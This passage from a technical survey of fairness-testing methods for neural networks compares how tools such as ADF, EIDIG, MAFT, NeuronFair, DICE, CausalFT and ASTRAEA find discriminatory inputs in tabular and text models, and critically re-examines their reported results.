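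In the local phase, ADF has a probability of 0.612 of picking working hours, because they affect the two outputs least. Country has a probability of 0.131, and its combined gradient is about five times as large as that of working hours. ADF picks working hours and subtracts 1, which gives a new IDI.

That step reverses the global phase's change to working hours. The global phase uses only the sign of a gradient, so it had moved working hours by a full unit even though they hardly mattered.

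The probabilities also show why local IDIs can be so alike. Hours and country together account for 74% of the choices. Both have many codes, and moving up or down by one code usually makes little difference. If the probabilities stayed about the same, most of the new records around this IDI would describe nearly the same person with different hours or a different country.

### Does the equal-sign rule widen the gap?

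An ordinary adversarial attack changes one record until the network's decision about it changes. The best-known version, the fast gradient sign method, moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is poorly suited to fairness testing, because a record and its partner, which differs only in a protected attribute such as race or sex, are often so close that they cross the decision boundary together. They say that changing features whose gradients have the same sign for both records can widen the gap between the two outputs.

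The mathematics does not support that explanation. If feature i changes by a small amount d<sub>i</sub>, the gap between the two losses changes by about

Σ<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub>(g<sub>i</sub> − g′<sub>i</sub>)

A feature's two gradients partly cancel when they have the same sign, but their sizes add up when the signs are opposite, because the same change then raises one loss and lowers the other. Features with opposite signs are therefore the natural choice for widening the gap, but these are the features ADF leaves unchanged.

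Zhang and colleagues reason that the difference between the gradients is zero for the chosen features, so the gap is probably at a local minimum and any change should widen it. But two gradients can have the same sign and still be far from equal, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Even if the difference were zero, the gap could just as well be at a maximum.

The rule can still find IDIs by moving both scores toward the cutoff until one crosses it. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5, a man scores 0.70, and the same record with the sex changed to female scores 0.64. Adding 1 to feature A lowers both scores by 0.05. After three steps the scores are 0.55 and 0.49, so the pair is discriminatory even though the gap is still 0.06. Adding 1 to feature B raises the man's score by 0.01 and lowers the woman's by 0.01. Three steps double the gap to 0.12, but both scores remain above the cutoff, and it would take 15 steps to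 make the pair discriminatory.

The equal-sign rule works by pushing both records towards the boundary until one of them crosses. In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues describe the global phase as moving records towards the boundary. The rule fails when a step is so large, relative to the gap between the two scores, that both records cross at once. If feature A lowered both scores by 0.21, they would fall to 0.49 and 0.43 in one step, and both people would be rejected. A wider gap makes this less likely, which is a good reason to choose the partner with the most different output.

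Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with adversarial attacks only on text, where ADF found about 20% more IDIs on average. This result does not support the equal-sign rule, because both text versions of ADF follow the gap formula much more closely than the version for tables does. One changes the word whose two gradients differ most, and the other also looks for the largest difference in effect.

*NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a later generator, uses a different rule. It adds the two gradients and follows the sign of the sum, so a feature on which they disagree still moves in the direction of the larger one. Running several such rules on the same network with the same seeds would show how much each contributes.

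### What each phase contributed

Zhang and colleagues measured the phases separately on six-layer networks. In the global phase, each tool had 1,000 attempts, or 600 on German Credit. The table shows how many of these attempts produced an IDI. The last column is an estimate of how many seeds would yield an IDI if a tester replaced ADF's ten rounds with ten random records.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Aequitas | Symbolic Generation | ADF | Ten random records per seed (estimate) |
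|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, sex | 37 | 54 | 334 | 314 |
| Census Income, race | 95 | 139 | 456 | 631 |
| Census Income, age | 101 | 291 | 658 | 655 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 43 | 142 | 872 | 356 |
| German Credit, personal status | 47 | 87 | 451 | 335 |
| German Credit, age | 175 | 247 | 594 | 581 |

ADF found on average 8.9 times as many global IDIs as Aequitas and 4.2 times as many as Symbolic Generation. But ADF can check up to ten records per seed. Aequitas samples at random in its global phase, and its results suggest that it checked one record per attempt. For sex in Census Income, 3.7% of its attempts succeeded, which is close to the 3.1% of records that Zhang and colleagues found to be IDIs in a separate random sample for the same network.

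If 3.7% of records are IDIs, the probability that ten random records include at least one is 1 − 0.963<sup>10</sup>, or 31%. That would be 314 successes in 1,000, close to ADF's 334. By this estimate, the gradients made a large difference on Bank Marketing and a moderate one for personal status in German Credit. They made almost no difference in three cases, and for race, ADF did worse than random sampling would have.

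The comparison is rough because random records come from the whole input space, while ADF usually stays within a few codes of a real row. IDIs may be rarer near real rows, but they are probably more useful to a tester who cares about realistic applicants. Still, a fair test of the gradients would use the same number of discrimination checks for every method.

The local comparison is fairer because all three tools started from the same IDIs and generated 1,000 records around each. For sex in Census Income, ADF found 321 IDIs, compared with 210 for Symbolic Generation and 189 for Aequitas; these appear to be averages per starting IDI. Across the six cases, ADF found about 2.5 times as many IDIs as Aequitas and 1.3 times as many as Symbolic Generation. ADF's total also grew steadily with more starting IDIs, while Aequitas's growth slowed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to Aequitas's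 shared probabilities and to duplicates.

ADF's local searches also overlap. With sex as the protected attribute, 334 starting IDIs with 321 local IDIs each would give about 107,000 in total, but a complete run found 47,644 distinct IDIs. If the averages hold for that run, more than half of the IDIs it found were repeats.

### EIDIG: fewer gradient computations

*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (2021) presented EIDIG, which keeps ADF's two phases but makes three changes. Wang and colleagues describe these changes in detail because MAFT reuses EIDIG's procedure.

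EIDIG uses the gradient of the network's probability for its current decision with respect to the input features, instead of the gradient of the loss. This saves some computation in every backward pass, but the first global step is still the same as ADF's for any correctly classified seed. The usual loss is −log q, where q is the probability of the label, so its gradient is −1/q times the gradient of q and points in exactly the opposite direction. ADF raises the loss and EIDIG lowers the probability, so both move the seed the same way.

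ADF and EIDIG differ when the network misclassifies the seed. ADF's published algorithm uses the true label, so raising the loss pushes a misclassified record further from the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues' census network was 88.15% accurate, so this could affect roughly one seed in eight. EIDIG uses the network's current decision instead, so it pushes these records towards the boundary. It can also turn back if a record and its partner cross the boundary together, whereas ADF would keep moving away.

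EIDIG adds momentum to the global phase. In each round, it adds half of the previous running total to the new gradient. If a feature's gradient is 0.4 in the first round and −0.1 in the second, the new total is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the search continues in its original direction. Momentum helps the search get past small irregularities in the network's output.

**EIDIG reuses gradients in the local phase.** A step of 1 changes a record so little that the old probabilities remain a good guide, so EIDIG recalculates them only every five steps. For 1,000 local steps around one IDI, it needs at most 400 gradients, counting both records in the pair, while ADF needs 2,000.

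According to the original paper, EIDIG generated 19.11% more IDIs than the best earlier method and was about 2.2 times as fast (a speedup of 121.49%). Later experiments support the speedup better than the increase in IDIs. When Quan and colleagues gave each tool 100,000 local steps, EIDIG found 15,438 IDIs from 100 starting points and 24,834 from 500, while ADF found 15% more from 100 and 11% more from 500. Wang and colleagues also measured a slightly lower success rate for EIDIG and attribute this to the outdated gradients in its local phase.

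EIDIG is therefore the better choice when computing time is limited. But if each discrimination check is slow, for example because the protected attributes have hundreds of combinations, recomputing the gradients as ADF does may be worth the extra time.

### MAFT: estimating gradients from answers

A tester without access to the network's internals can estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time. MAFT adds a small amount h to feature i, runs the model again and divides the change in its output by h:

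g<sub>i</sub> ≈ (f(x + h·e<sub>i</sub>) − f(x)) / h

Here f(x) is the probability the model outputs, and e<sub>i</sub> is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = x² at x = 2, where the true gradient is 4. With a step of h = 0.001, the estimate is (2.001² − 2²) / 0.001 = 4.001. MAFT uses such estimates wherever EIDIG would use real gradients.

A record with 13 features takes 14 model outputs per gradient, one for the original and one for each changed copy. MAFT puts all the copies into a single batch, so the number of calls to the model doesn't depend on the number of features. Batching saves a lot of time on a tester's own computer, especially for MEPS15, a dataset with 137 features, on which the unbatched version was very slow. It doesn't lower the bill from a web service that charges per record. With 13 features, up to 200 recalculations around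 one IDI would take up to 200 × 2 × 14 = 5,600 outputs, not counting discrimination checks.

Wang and colleagues tested MAFT with values of h from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10. At 10<sup>−6</sup> and below, MAFT did worse than ADF because the changes in the output were too small for the computer to measure accurately. Above 10<sup>−5</sup>, the differences were not statistically significant, although the success rate dropped visibly at 10.

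They recommend h = 1 for encoded tables. This suits the search, which moves in steps of 1, because the estimate is then the exact effect of adding 1 to a feature. The estimate is less reliable for a step down, because MAFT tests only the value above. When a feature is already at its maximum, MAFT queries the model with a code that does not exist.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues compared the tools on seven datasets, with 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Each tool started from up to 1,000 seeds and made 1,000 local attempts around every global IDI. The table shows MAFT's average results relative to those of the other tools.

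| Compared with | IDIs found by MAFT | Speed of MAFT, in IDIs per second |
|---|---|---|
| ADF | 7.92% more | 70.77% higher |
| EIDIG | 5.58% more | 15.91% lower |
| Aequitas | 1,369.42% more | 28.41% lower |

The numbers of IDIs found by ADF, EIDIG and MAFT did not differ significantly, nor did the speeds of EIDIG and MAFT. Estimated gradients therefore seem to work about as well as real ones, but there is no good evidence that they work better. The result also casts further doubt on EIDIG's 19% advantage in the number of IDIs found.

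Wang and colleagues compared the estimates with EIDIG's real gradients to find out why the estimates work. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction, and the average was above 0.8 on most of the 14 combinations. Moderate errors in the estimates have little effect because the global phase needs only correct signs and the local phase needs only a rough ranking of the features.

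MAFT needs the model's probabilities. For a model that returns only decisions, Wang and colleagues suggest treating each decision as a probability of 0 or 1, an approach they call coarse. Every gradient estimate is then zero unless a single change to the input flips the decision, so the search gets almost no guidance.

### When the gradient vanishes

A gradient is a product of factors from every layer, so it can become extremely small or exactly zero. This often happens when the network is very confident. Many networks turn a raw score, called the logit, into a probability p in their last step. The gradient of p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Neurons with the common ReLU activation function also pass on a gradient of zero whenever their input is negative.

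Zheng and colleagues warn that vanishing gradients can make ADF and EIDIG fail, and that small ones lead to very similar records. The steps of ADF explain both effects:

- **In the global phase,** a tiny gradient does no harm as long as its sign is correct. But if every gradient is exactly zero, ADF changes nothing and can check the same record ten times.
- **In the local phase,** one very small gradient can dominate the choice of features. Suppose 11 of the 12 unprotected features have a combined gradient of 0.001 and the last has 0.000001. ADF picks the last one 98.9% of the time, so nearly all the new records differ in that feature alone. If a combined gradient is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero.

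To detect these problems, a tester can count the seeds that never change during the global phase and record how often the local phase picks each feature. Which of several remedies applies depends on the cause.

When a network makes a confident, correct decision, the loss gradient used by ADF and the probability gradient used by EIDIG both shrink towards zero. The gradient of the logit does not contain the factor p(1 − p). ADF's definition already allows a tester to use the logit in place of the loss, so this is the simplest remedy when the last step causes the gradient to shrink. Using the logit does not help if the gradient vanishes in earlier layers.

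NeuronFair tries to change the activity of selected neurons in a hidden layer instead of the network's final output. The gradient then passes through fewer layers, so it is less likely to vanish. NeuronFair also uses momentum, which can carry the search across a flat region but doesn't help if a seed's first gradient is zero.

*fAux* (2022) tests fairness by comparing a model's gradients with those of an auxiliary model, and it offers two variants for unreliable gradients. One uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path between a reference input and the record, so a single flat spot has less effect. The other divides each gradient by its length. For ADF, dividing by the length would stop one record in a pair from outweighing the other in the local phase, but it would not change any signs in the global phase or help when a gradient is zero.

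A larger step can help where the exact gradient is zero. With h = 1, MAFT measures how the network's confidence changes when an input value moves by one whole code, so it can detect a change just beyond a flat spot. The larger step does not help if the network is equally confident one code away.

Quan and colleagues tested networks that the repair method Faire had already made fairer. Their genetic search, GRFT, which doesn't use gradients, found roughly three times as many IDIs as EIDIG. It took 84 seconds on average, less than 1% of EIDIG's time. They did not trace this result to vanishing gradients, and it may also reflect the many more starting IDIs that GRFT collects from each seed. Still, the result is a good reason to try a black-box search on a network with few IDIs, even when the gradients are available.

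## Guiding the search by neurons, starting records and related features

Several later tools go beyond the output and loss gradients that guide ADF and EIDIG. NeuronFair follows neurons inside the network, DICE uses a finer measure of discrimination, I&D looks for better starting records, and CausalFT uses the links between features.

### Following the neurons that react most

NeuronFair is based on an observation by Zheng and colleagues: when they changed the protected attribute in many different records, largely the same neurons reacted strongly each time. To find these neurons, the tool runs N dataset records x<sub>i</sub> and their partners x′<sub>i</sub> through the network and averages how much the output of each neuron k changes:

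z<sub>k</sub> = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> |f<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) − f<sub>k</sub>(x′<sub>i</sub>)|

It rescales these averages to between 0 and 1, picks the layer that reacts most overall, and labels the neurons above a threshold "biased". The threshold is the value t at which the share of neurons above t equals t. In the Census Income network, with sex as the protected attribute, 24 of the 32 neurons in the second hidden layer got the label, so the label is not very selective.

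The search then changes the unprotected features to raise a loss computed on the biased neurons, plus a few random ones for variety:

J = −Σ<sub>k</sub> f<sub>k</sub>(x′) log f<sub>k</sub>(x)

Suppose a neuron outputs 0.8 for the partner. If its output for the record falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the neuron's share of the loss rises from 0.55 to 1.84, so the search favors changes that move the two outputs apart. But the loss can also rise when the two outputs are equal. If both go from 0.1 to 0.3, the neuron's share rises from 0.23 to 0.36.

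Zheng and colleagues compared the tools on eight combinations of tabular dataset and protected attribute. For race in Census Income, NeuronFair found 172,995 distinct IDIs and EIDIG found 88,650. Their success rates were similar, at 34.2% and 32.8%, so NeuronFair found more mainly because it generated about twice as many distinct inputs. It generated more because its global phase found more IDIs, each of which starts another local search. In a separate test of 1,000 inputs per tool, NeuronFair found 959 global IDIs and EIDIG found 459. EIDIG did slightly better in the local search around each starting point.

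The extra guidance takes little time. On average, NeuronFair needed 79% of EIDIG's time and about half of ADF's to produce 1,000 IDIs. It did worse than both on a version of COMPAS with 400 mostly empty columns, where only 1.6% of the inputs it generated were IDIs.

Later experiments disagree about how large the advantage is. In the DICE experiments, which ran the older tools for 15 minutes on 21 combinations of dataset and attribute, NeuronFair found more IDIs than ADF in 7 and fewer in 12. Du and Chen gave every tool 10,000 distinct inputs instead of a fixed time, and found NeuronFair the best of six generators on both of their neural networks. NeuronFair is worth trying when ADF or EIDIG turns few seeds into IDIs and the tester has access to the network's internals.

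### Measuring discrimination in bits

Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, presented DICE, which measures how much information about a person's protected attributes reaches the network's output. DICE runs a record with all m combinations of protected values and groups the resulting scores, so that scores in one group differ by no more than 0.025. If there are k groups with n<sub>1</sub>, …, n<sub>k</sub> members, the two measures are

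Q<sub>∞</sub> = log<sub>2</sub> k

Q<sub>1</sub> = log<sub>2</sub> m − Σ<sub>i</sub> (n<sub>i</sub>/m) log<sub>2</sub> n<sub>i</sub>

Their example has two sexes, two races and four age groups, which makes 16 combinations.

| Person | Sizes of the score groups | Q<sub>∞</sub>, in bits | Q<sub>1</sub>, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 16 groups of 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 2 |
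| Fourth | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.32 | 1.88 |

The score reveals nothing about the first person's protected values but identifies the second person's exact combination. Of the other two cases, Q<sub>∞</sub> ranks the fourth person's as more severe because it has more groups, while Q<sub>1</sub> ranks the third's as more severe. DICE searches for a high Q<sub>∞</sub>, which ranks cases in the same order as HyFair's count of groups. It has the same weakness, since all the groups may lie on one side of the cutoff.

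In its global phase, DICE picks two variants from the largest group and changes the features whose gradients have the same sign for both, to try to split the group. ADF uses the same rule, which is not well suited to separating two scores. The local phase uses a general-purpose optimiser to spread the scores over more groups, so it can make progress before any decision changes.

In one-hour runs on Census Income, DICE generated 230,593 records on average and raised the maximum number of groups from about 14 to 36. Only about six records reached the maximum, so the measure is useful for deciding which failures to look at first. The paper's main figure for this network is 4.05 bits out of a possible 5.3, but 36 groups correspond to 5.2 bits, so 4.05 is probably an average over many records.

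DICE also did well at finding ordinary IDIs in the 15-minute comparison, which protected one attribute at a time.

| Tool | IDIs for sex in Census Income | Average success rate in the local phase | Average time to 1,000 IDIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 10,400 | 20.6% | 198 s |
| ADF | 18,200 | 33.0% | 179 s |
| NeuronFair | 21,600 | 29.6% | 135 s |
| DICE | 79,000 | 78.2% | 57 s |

Monjezi and colleagues credit the smoother feedback, but they did not test DICE without it. They also do not mention removing duplicates. Every step requires a run for each combination of protected values, 90 in the full Census Income experiment. That computation is worthwhile when a tester protects several attributes together or has more failures than anyone can examine.

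### Do the neurons explain the discrimination?

NeuronFair's activation differences show which neurons respond when the protected attribute changes, but not whether those neurons affect the decision. A neuron may respond strongly to sex while later layers give its output almost no weight, or the responses of two neurons may cancel out.

Zheng and colleagues say that discrimination fell when they set the strongly reacting neurons to zero, and conclude that these neurons cause it. They don't give figures for this trial or say how accurate the network remained. Setting much of a layer to zero could make a network give nearly everyone the same answer, which would remove IDIs even if those neurons did not cause them.

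DICE provides better evidence because it intervenes on one neuron at a time and checks the accuracy. It first finds the layer where the differences between variants grow most. It then sets each neuron in that layer to an active value and, separately, to roughly zero, using only values that keep accuracy within five percentage points of the original, and compares the number of score groups. In the Census Income network, switching off neuron 15 of the second layer reduced the average from 22.7 groups to 18.2, and switching on neuron 19 reduced it to 18.7. Each change alone lowered accuracy from 88% to 85%. The largest effect was in a network that predicts whether students pass, where switching on one neuron reduced the average from 6.4 groups to 2.3 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

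These effects are causal, but they do not explain the discrimination. Forcing a neuron to a constant removes all the information it carried, including information about education or working hours, so the scores may move closer together for reasons unrelated to sex or race. Checking whether the same intervention also shrinks the network's response to unprotected features would be a useful control. The discrimination is also usually not confined to one neuron. In Census Income, three neurons had effects of 18%, 16% and 10% when switched off, and in three of the ten networks DICE found no neuron worth switching off. Monjezi and colleagues compare the method to pointing out suspicious lines of code and say that it is not meant to interpret the network.

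They also suggest that a fault in the input layer points to biased training data, while one in an inner layer points to the training process. That inference is weak because a network learns its inner layers from the data, so biased labels can make neurons in any layer react to sex.

Locating the neurons took 9 to 26 minutes per network. This may be worthwhile for a team that plans to modify the network, but it has no benefit for someone who only needs IDIs.

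Face images pose another problem because they have no field for sex or race. NeuronFair makes small changes to the pixels until a separate classifier predicts a different sex, although a person might still see the same face. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, presented DeepFAIT, which instead uses an image generator called CycleGAN. CycleGAN trains one model to turn faces from group A into faces from group B and another to turn them back. Training penalises the models if the round trip does not recover the original face, which discourages unrelated changes.

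DeepFAIT selects neurons with a significance test. The test compares each neuron's activation differences in pairs that received different decisions with those in pairs that received the same decision. Unlike NeuronFair's average, this links the neurons to changed decisions, though only by correlation. The most demanding step is training CycleGAN for the relevant groups, which makes sense only for images, where a tester cannot change a person's group by editing a field.

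### Starting from records that already fail

Most generators choose their seeds without consulting the network, so few seeds are IDIs. I&D, the method in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, chooses them by training a second network:

1. Copy the training data and change the protected attribute in every record, swapping the two values if there are only two and otherwise choosing a new value at random. Keep the labels.
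2. Train a second network of the same design on the altered data.
3. Run both networks on every record in the dataset. Where they disagree, run the discrimination check on the original network.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributed to the decision, cluster the IDIs by these contributions, and take seeds from the clusters in turn.

Suppose the original network gives a man a score of 0.56 and an otherwise identical woman 0.44. The second network was trained on data with the sexes swapped, so it should give the man about 0.44. The two networks score him differently, which suggests that his record is an IDI.

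In tests with 1,000 seeds, 41.5% of the seeds from I&D were IDIs on average, compared with 11.2% of seeds from ordinary clusters and 4.1% of random seeds. The next table shows what I&D added to four generators, each limited to 100 seeds and 100 local steps per seed. The figures are averages over seven combinations of dataset and attribute.

| Generator | IDIs with its own seeds | IDIs with seeds from I&D |
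|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 123 | 3,225 |
| Symbolic Generation | 371 | 415 |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 |

The average across all four tools rose from 1,803 to 3,038, but most of the increase came from Aequitas. The other three together gained 26%. With good seeds, Aequitas found slightly more IDIs than EIDIG did with its own seeds, although Aequitas uses no gradients. Some of the advantage of gradient-based tools in such short runs may therefore come from finding a first IDI more often.

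I&D took 2.7 seconds on average, but it requires the labelled training data and the network's design, which an outside auditor may not have. The experiments leave out a simpler alternative, which is to run the discrimination check on every row of the dataset. For sex in Census Income, this takes about 65,000 runs of the model, no more than running two networks on every row, and it finds every IDI in the file. I&D makes more sense when protected attributes have many combinations. With 710 combinations per record, the full check would take about 23 million runs, whereas I&D would run it only on records where the networks disagree.

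### Letting a related feature vary

Du and Chen's tool, CausalFT, changes one related feature along with the protected attribute during the search, then restores the standard definition afterwards. It works with an existing white-box or black-box generator.

CausalFT first estimates a causal graph from the training data, with arrows from features to those they influence. It uses LiNGAM, a method that assumes linear relationships. Among the features with a direct arrow from the protected attribute s, it selects the one with the highest value of

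c(s, r) = (θ/n²) Σ<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>b</sub> |P(y | do(s = a)) − P(y | do(r = b))|

Here r is the candidate feature, θ is the strength of the arrow, and do(s = a) means setting s to a and letting the rest of the graph respond. The sums run over the values of both features, and dividing by n² gives the average. The score combines how strongly the protected attribute influences the candidate feature with how differently the two affect the label y.

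Du and Chen illustrate the search with age as the protected attribute and suppose that the selected feature is hours per week. (In their Census Income experiment, the tool actually selected marital status for age.) The table gives the codes for age and hours per week. The other nine fields are the same within a pair.

| Stage | First record: age, hours | Second record: age, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard starting pair | 25, 7 | 11, 7 |
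| CausalFT's starting pair | 25, 7 | 11, 1 |
| After the generator changes other fields | 25, 7 | 11, 1 |
| First repaired pair | 25, 7 | 17, 7 |
| Second repaired pair | 11, 1 | 13, 1 |

The generator leaves age and hours unchanged while it changes the other fields. If the two records in the final pair receive different decisions, either age or hours could be responsible, so the pair does not meet the standard definition. CausalFT therefore searches the test data to give each record a new partner that differs from it only in age and receives a different decision, and discards the record if it finds none. For age in Census Income, on a five-layer network, the search produced 4,877 pairs on average, compared with 2,816 without CausalFT. About 940 needed this repair, which succeeded for 713.

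The main experiment covered 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, drawn from eight datasets. Each was tested with four models, six generators and three measures, which gave 1,296 cases. CausalFT significantly improved the result in 1,209 of them (93%). In one of the larger gains, NeuronFair found 3,440 IDIs among 10,000 inputs with CausalFT, up from 3,020 without it, when testing for sex in a Dutch census dataset. But only a third of the cases concern IDIs. The rest measure gaps between groups in the generated records, and a wider gap among artificial records is less clearly a better test result.

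Du and Chen also compared CausalFT with a method that selects the related feature by correlation. CausalFT did better in 831 of 1,296 cases (64%), and the two performed similarly in 432. Both methods selected the same feature for six of the 18 combinations, which account for exactly 432 cases. Where they selected different features, CausalFT therefore did better in 831 of 864 cases (96%).

That supports the selection method, but not necessarily the causal graph. In the graph for Census Income, age influences sex through marital status, which makes no sense as a claim about people. LiNGAM's graphs were more stable across resampled data than those of two alternatives, but a stable graph can still be wrong. A wrong arrow, like a poor tree in Symbolic Generation, cannot create false IDIs, but it can send the search in a less useful direction.

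A second doubt concerns the repaired pairs. Du and Chen say that each pair they count includes a record from the test data, which would make the results more realistic. The German Credit test data has only 300 records, which could form at most 1,200 pairs that differ only in the column they call gender, even if that column had five codes. Yet for the five-layer network they count about 3,250 pairs that met the standard definition before any repair, so the rule and the count cannot both be right as described.

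The causal analysis took 8 to 78 seconds, and the total extra time was at most about 270 seconds. Connecting CausalFT to a generator takes 50 to 100 lines of code and requires the training data. This overhead is small for a test that runs before release. But the experiment gave each tool the same number of inputs, not the same amount of time. A tester with a fast generator should therefore first check whether a few more minutes of ordinary searching would find as many new IDIs.

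## Generating tests for text

Words in a sentence are harder to change than fields in a table because each word depends on those around it. A generator for tables can change an age or an occupation without touching the other fields, and the result is at least a valid record. But a program that altered "The nurse took a plane to her hometown" one random word at a time would soon produce nonsense. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason random sampling and Aequitas do not work for text.

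Word embedding causes another problem. It turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Adding 1 to one of those numbers nearly always produces a vector that matches no word, so testers cannot use the unit steps that ADF and Aequitas take on tabular data. The constraint solver in Symbolic Generation has the same problem, because few of its solutions would correspond to a word.

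Text generators either build sentences from parts that fit together or start from a real sentence and restrict which words can change.

### Templates and grammars

A template is a sentence with a slot for a group word, like those behind the ready-made sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus. CheckList, a tool that Ribeiro and colleagues presented in 2020, lets testers write their own:

1. Write a sentence with slots, such as "I am a [religion] [job]".
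2. Fill the slots from word lists. A masked language model, which is a network trained to guess missing words, can suggest entries.
3. State the expected behaviour. In a fairness test, the prediction should stay the same when the religion changes.
4. Run the model and count the sentences where the prediction changes.

This template gives pairs such as "I am a Muslim teacher" and "I am a Christian teacher". The sentences in each pair differ only in the religion named, but the tests cover only sentences that someone thought to write.

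BiasFinder, which Asyrofi and colleagues presented in 2021, makes templates from real reviews. It finds the words in a review that refer to a person and turns them into slots. In a film review containing "Maria is superb, and her last scene made me cry", it creates one slot for the name and one for the pronoun, then fills them with matching values such as "Mark" and "his". If a sentiment classifier labels one version positive and the other negative, the pair is discriminatory. These sentences are more varied than handwritten ones, but the method relies on software that links pronouns to people. If the software missed the pronoun, the new review would praise Mark and "her" last scene, and that error could have caused the change in label.

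A grammar can replace many separate templates. It is a set of rules for building sentences, for example that a sentence can consist of "The", an occupation, "feels" and an emotion. Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2022), in *ASTRAEA*, use grammars in two phases:

1. Choose among the rules at random to generate sentences, pair those that differ only in a protected word, and compare the model's outputs.
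2. Work out which words are mainly responsible for the failures, and generate more sentences containing them.

One pair of test sentences, "The CEO feels enraged" and "The cleaner feels enraged", treats occupation as the protected attribute. Google's sentiment service scored the first at −0.7 and the second at 0.6. Both sentences are clearly negative, so the tester knows that the second score is wrong. If a model gave different decisions to a pair of loan applicants, the pair alone would not show which decision was wrong.

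Soremekun and colleagues used ASTRAEA to test 18 systems for three language tasks. It generated more than 573,000 test cases and found more than 102,000 fairness violations, a rate of about 18%. ASTRAEA's second phase raised the violation rate by a factor of 1.6.

The metamorphic relation depends on the task. Two sentiment labels should be equal, but a masked language model returns probabilities, so the tester has to choose a tolerance. When BERT, one such model, filled the blank in a sentence about a doctor travelling to "his" or "her" hometown, it gave "his" a probability of 70.0% and "her" 17.9%. For a nurse, it gave "her" 69.1% and "his" 18.2%. Soremekun and colleagues leave the expected result to the tester, who might want equal probabilities or ones that reflect the US workforce, in which about 44% of doctors are women. BERT's probabilities for doctors are far from both targets.

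ASTRAEA was 26 times as effective as MT-NLP, a method that alters existing text, at generating inputs that cause errors. It was only 1.03 times as effective as the template-based CheckList at revealing fairness errors, so its main advantage over templates is probably that it identifies the words behind the failures. Changing its grammar for a new task typically takes just 10 to 15 minutes.

### Replacing words with gradients: ADF

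ADF starts from a real text that contains a word from the protected list. In each round of the global phase, it runs the discrimination check and chooses a partner as it does for tables. It then changes one word:

1. Compute the gradients for every unprotected word in the text and its partner. Each gradient is a vector, and the word's impact is the largest difference between any two matching numbers in its two vectors.
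2. Take the word with the greatest impact and look up its ten most similar words.
3. Replace it with the one whose direction best matches the gradient.

The local phase favours words with small gradients, as it does with attributes in tabular data. It then replaces the chosen word with one picked at random from its ten similar words.

The direction of the word replacement in step 3 is worth checking in any reimplementation, because it depends on which gradient is used. The published formula compares the gradient with the old word's vector minus the new one's, so the replacement moves against the gradient. This is the right direction for the gradient of the correct label's score. With the gradient of the loss, which ADF follows upwards for tabular data, the formula would move the text away from the decision boundary.

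In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a comment contains the protected word "African", and its partner has "Latino" instead. The unprotected word with the greatest impact is "Jews", and its ten similar words are "Jewish", "Christians", "Nazis", "Catholics", "Muslims", "Arabs", "Jew", "Germans", "Gypsies" and "Orthodox". Similar words are not necessarily synonyms, and most of these name a different group, because embeddings place words together when they occur in similar contexts, even if their meanings are opposed. Replacing "Jews" with "Gypsies" makes the comment an IDI. A local step then changes "many" to "several" and produces another IDI.

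The final pair is still valid, but the original comment passed the check and failed only after a second group name changed. The network's response to one group name therefore seems to depend on which other group the comment mentions. ADF counts this as a result for ethnicity alone. A tester can avoid the problem by keeping all group words fixed, not just those on the list under test.

In the main text experiment, Zhang and colleagues used two datasets, Wikipedia Comments and Jigsaw Comments, with four protected attributes each. On each dataset they trained an LSTM and a GRU, which are recurrent networks that read a text word by word and carry a summary forward. The networks had three layers with 10 hidden units and were 85.8% to 90.7% accurate. Each test used at most 1,000 seeds.

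No earlier generator in the comparison worked on text, so the baseline replaced random words with random similar words. The table gives the totals of the published counts for all 16 combinations of dataset, network and attribute, which used 13,616 seeds in total.

| Result in the global phase | Seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IDI before any change | 692 | 5.1% |
| Became an IDI through random replacements | 521 | 3.8% |
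| Became an IDI through the three steps above | 2,105 | 15.5% |
| Became an IDI through ADF's other text version | 4,947 | 36.3% |

The other version adapts HotFlip, an attack on text classifiers. This version goes through the whole comment and can replace many words in one round, so its higher count probably comes with larger changes to the text.

In the local phase, 91.7% of the distinct texts ADF generated were IDIs, compared with 82.7% of those generated by random replacement. Even the random rate is about twice ADF's 40.9% on tabular data. This is likely because changing one ordinary word in an 80-word comment seldom affects the decision, so almost any edit of an IDI gives another IDI.

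ADF found 2.47 million local IDIs, 2.6 times as many as the baseline, mostly because it had more starting points (2,797 against 1,213). Testers should therefore report the number of distinct starting comments as well as the total, because a thousand versions of one comment may all show the same fault.

### Changing two attributes at once: HINTER

A large language model generates text in response to a prompt. If the prompt asks for a label from a fixed list, the model works as a classifier and the ordinary pair test still applies. Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HINTER*, use this to look for intersectional discrimination, which involves several protected attributes together. Their tool does the following:

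1. Find words in a text that relate to two attributes, using a dictionary built from social media posts. It has 116 words for race, 230 for gender and 98 for body.
2. Make three altered texts, one with the first word replaced, one with the second replaced and one with both replaced.
3. Discard altered texts whose grammatical structure does not match the original.
4. Compare the model's labels. A violation is hidden if the label changes only when both words change.

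In one example, GPT-3.5 gave a negative label to a film review that mentions "people who make the world laugh" and "British moviegoers". Replacing "people" with "trans women" or "British" with "Pakistani" did not change the label, but making both replacements changed it to positive.

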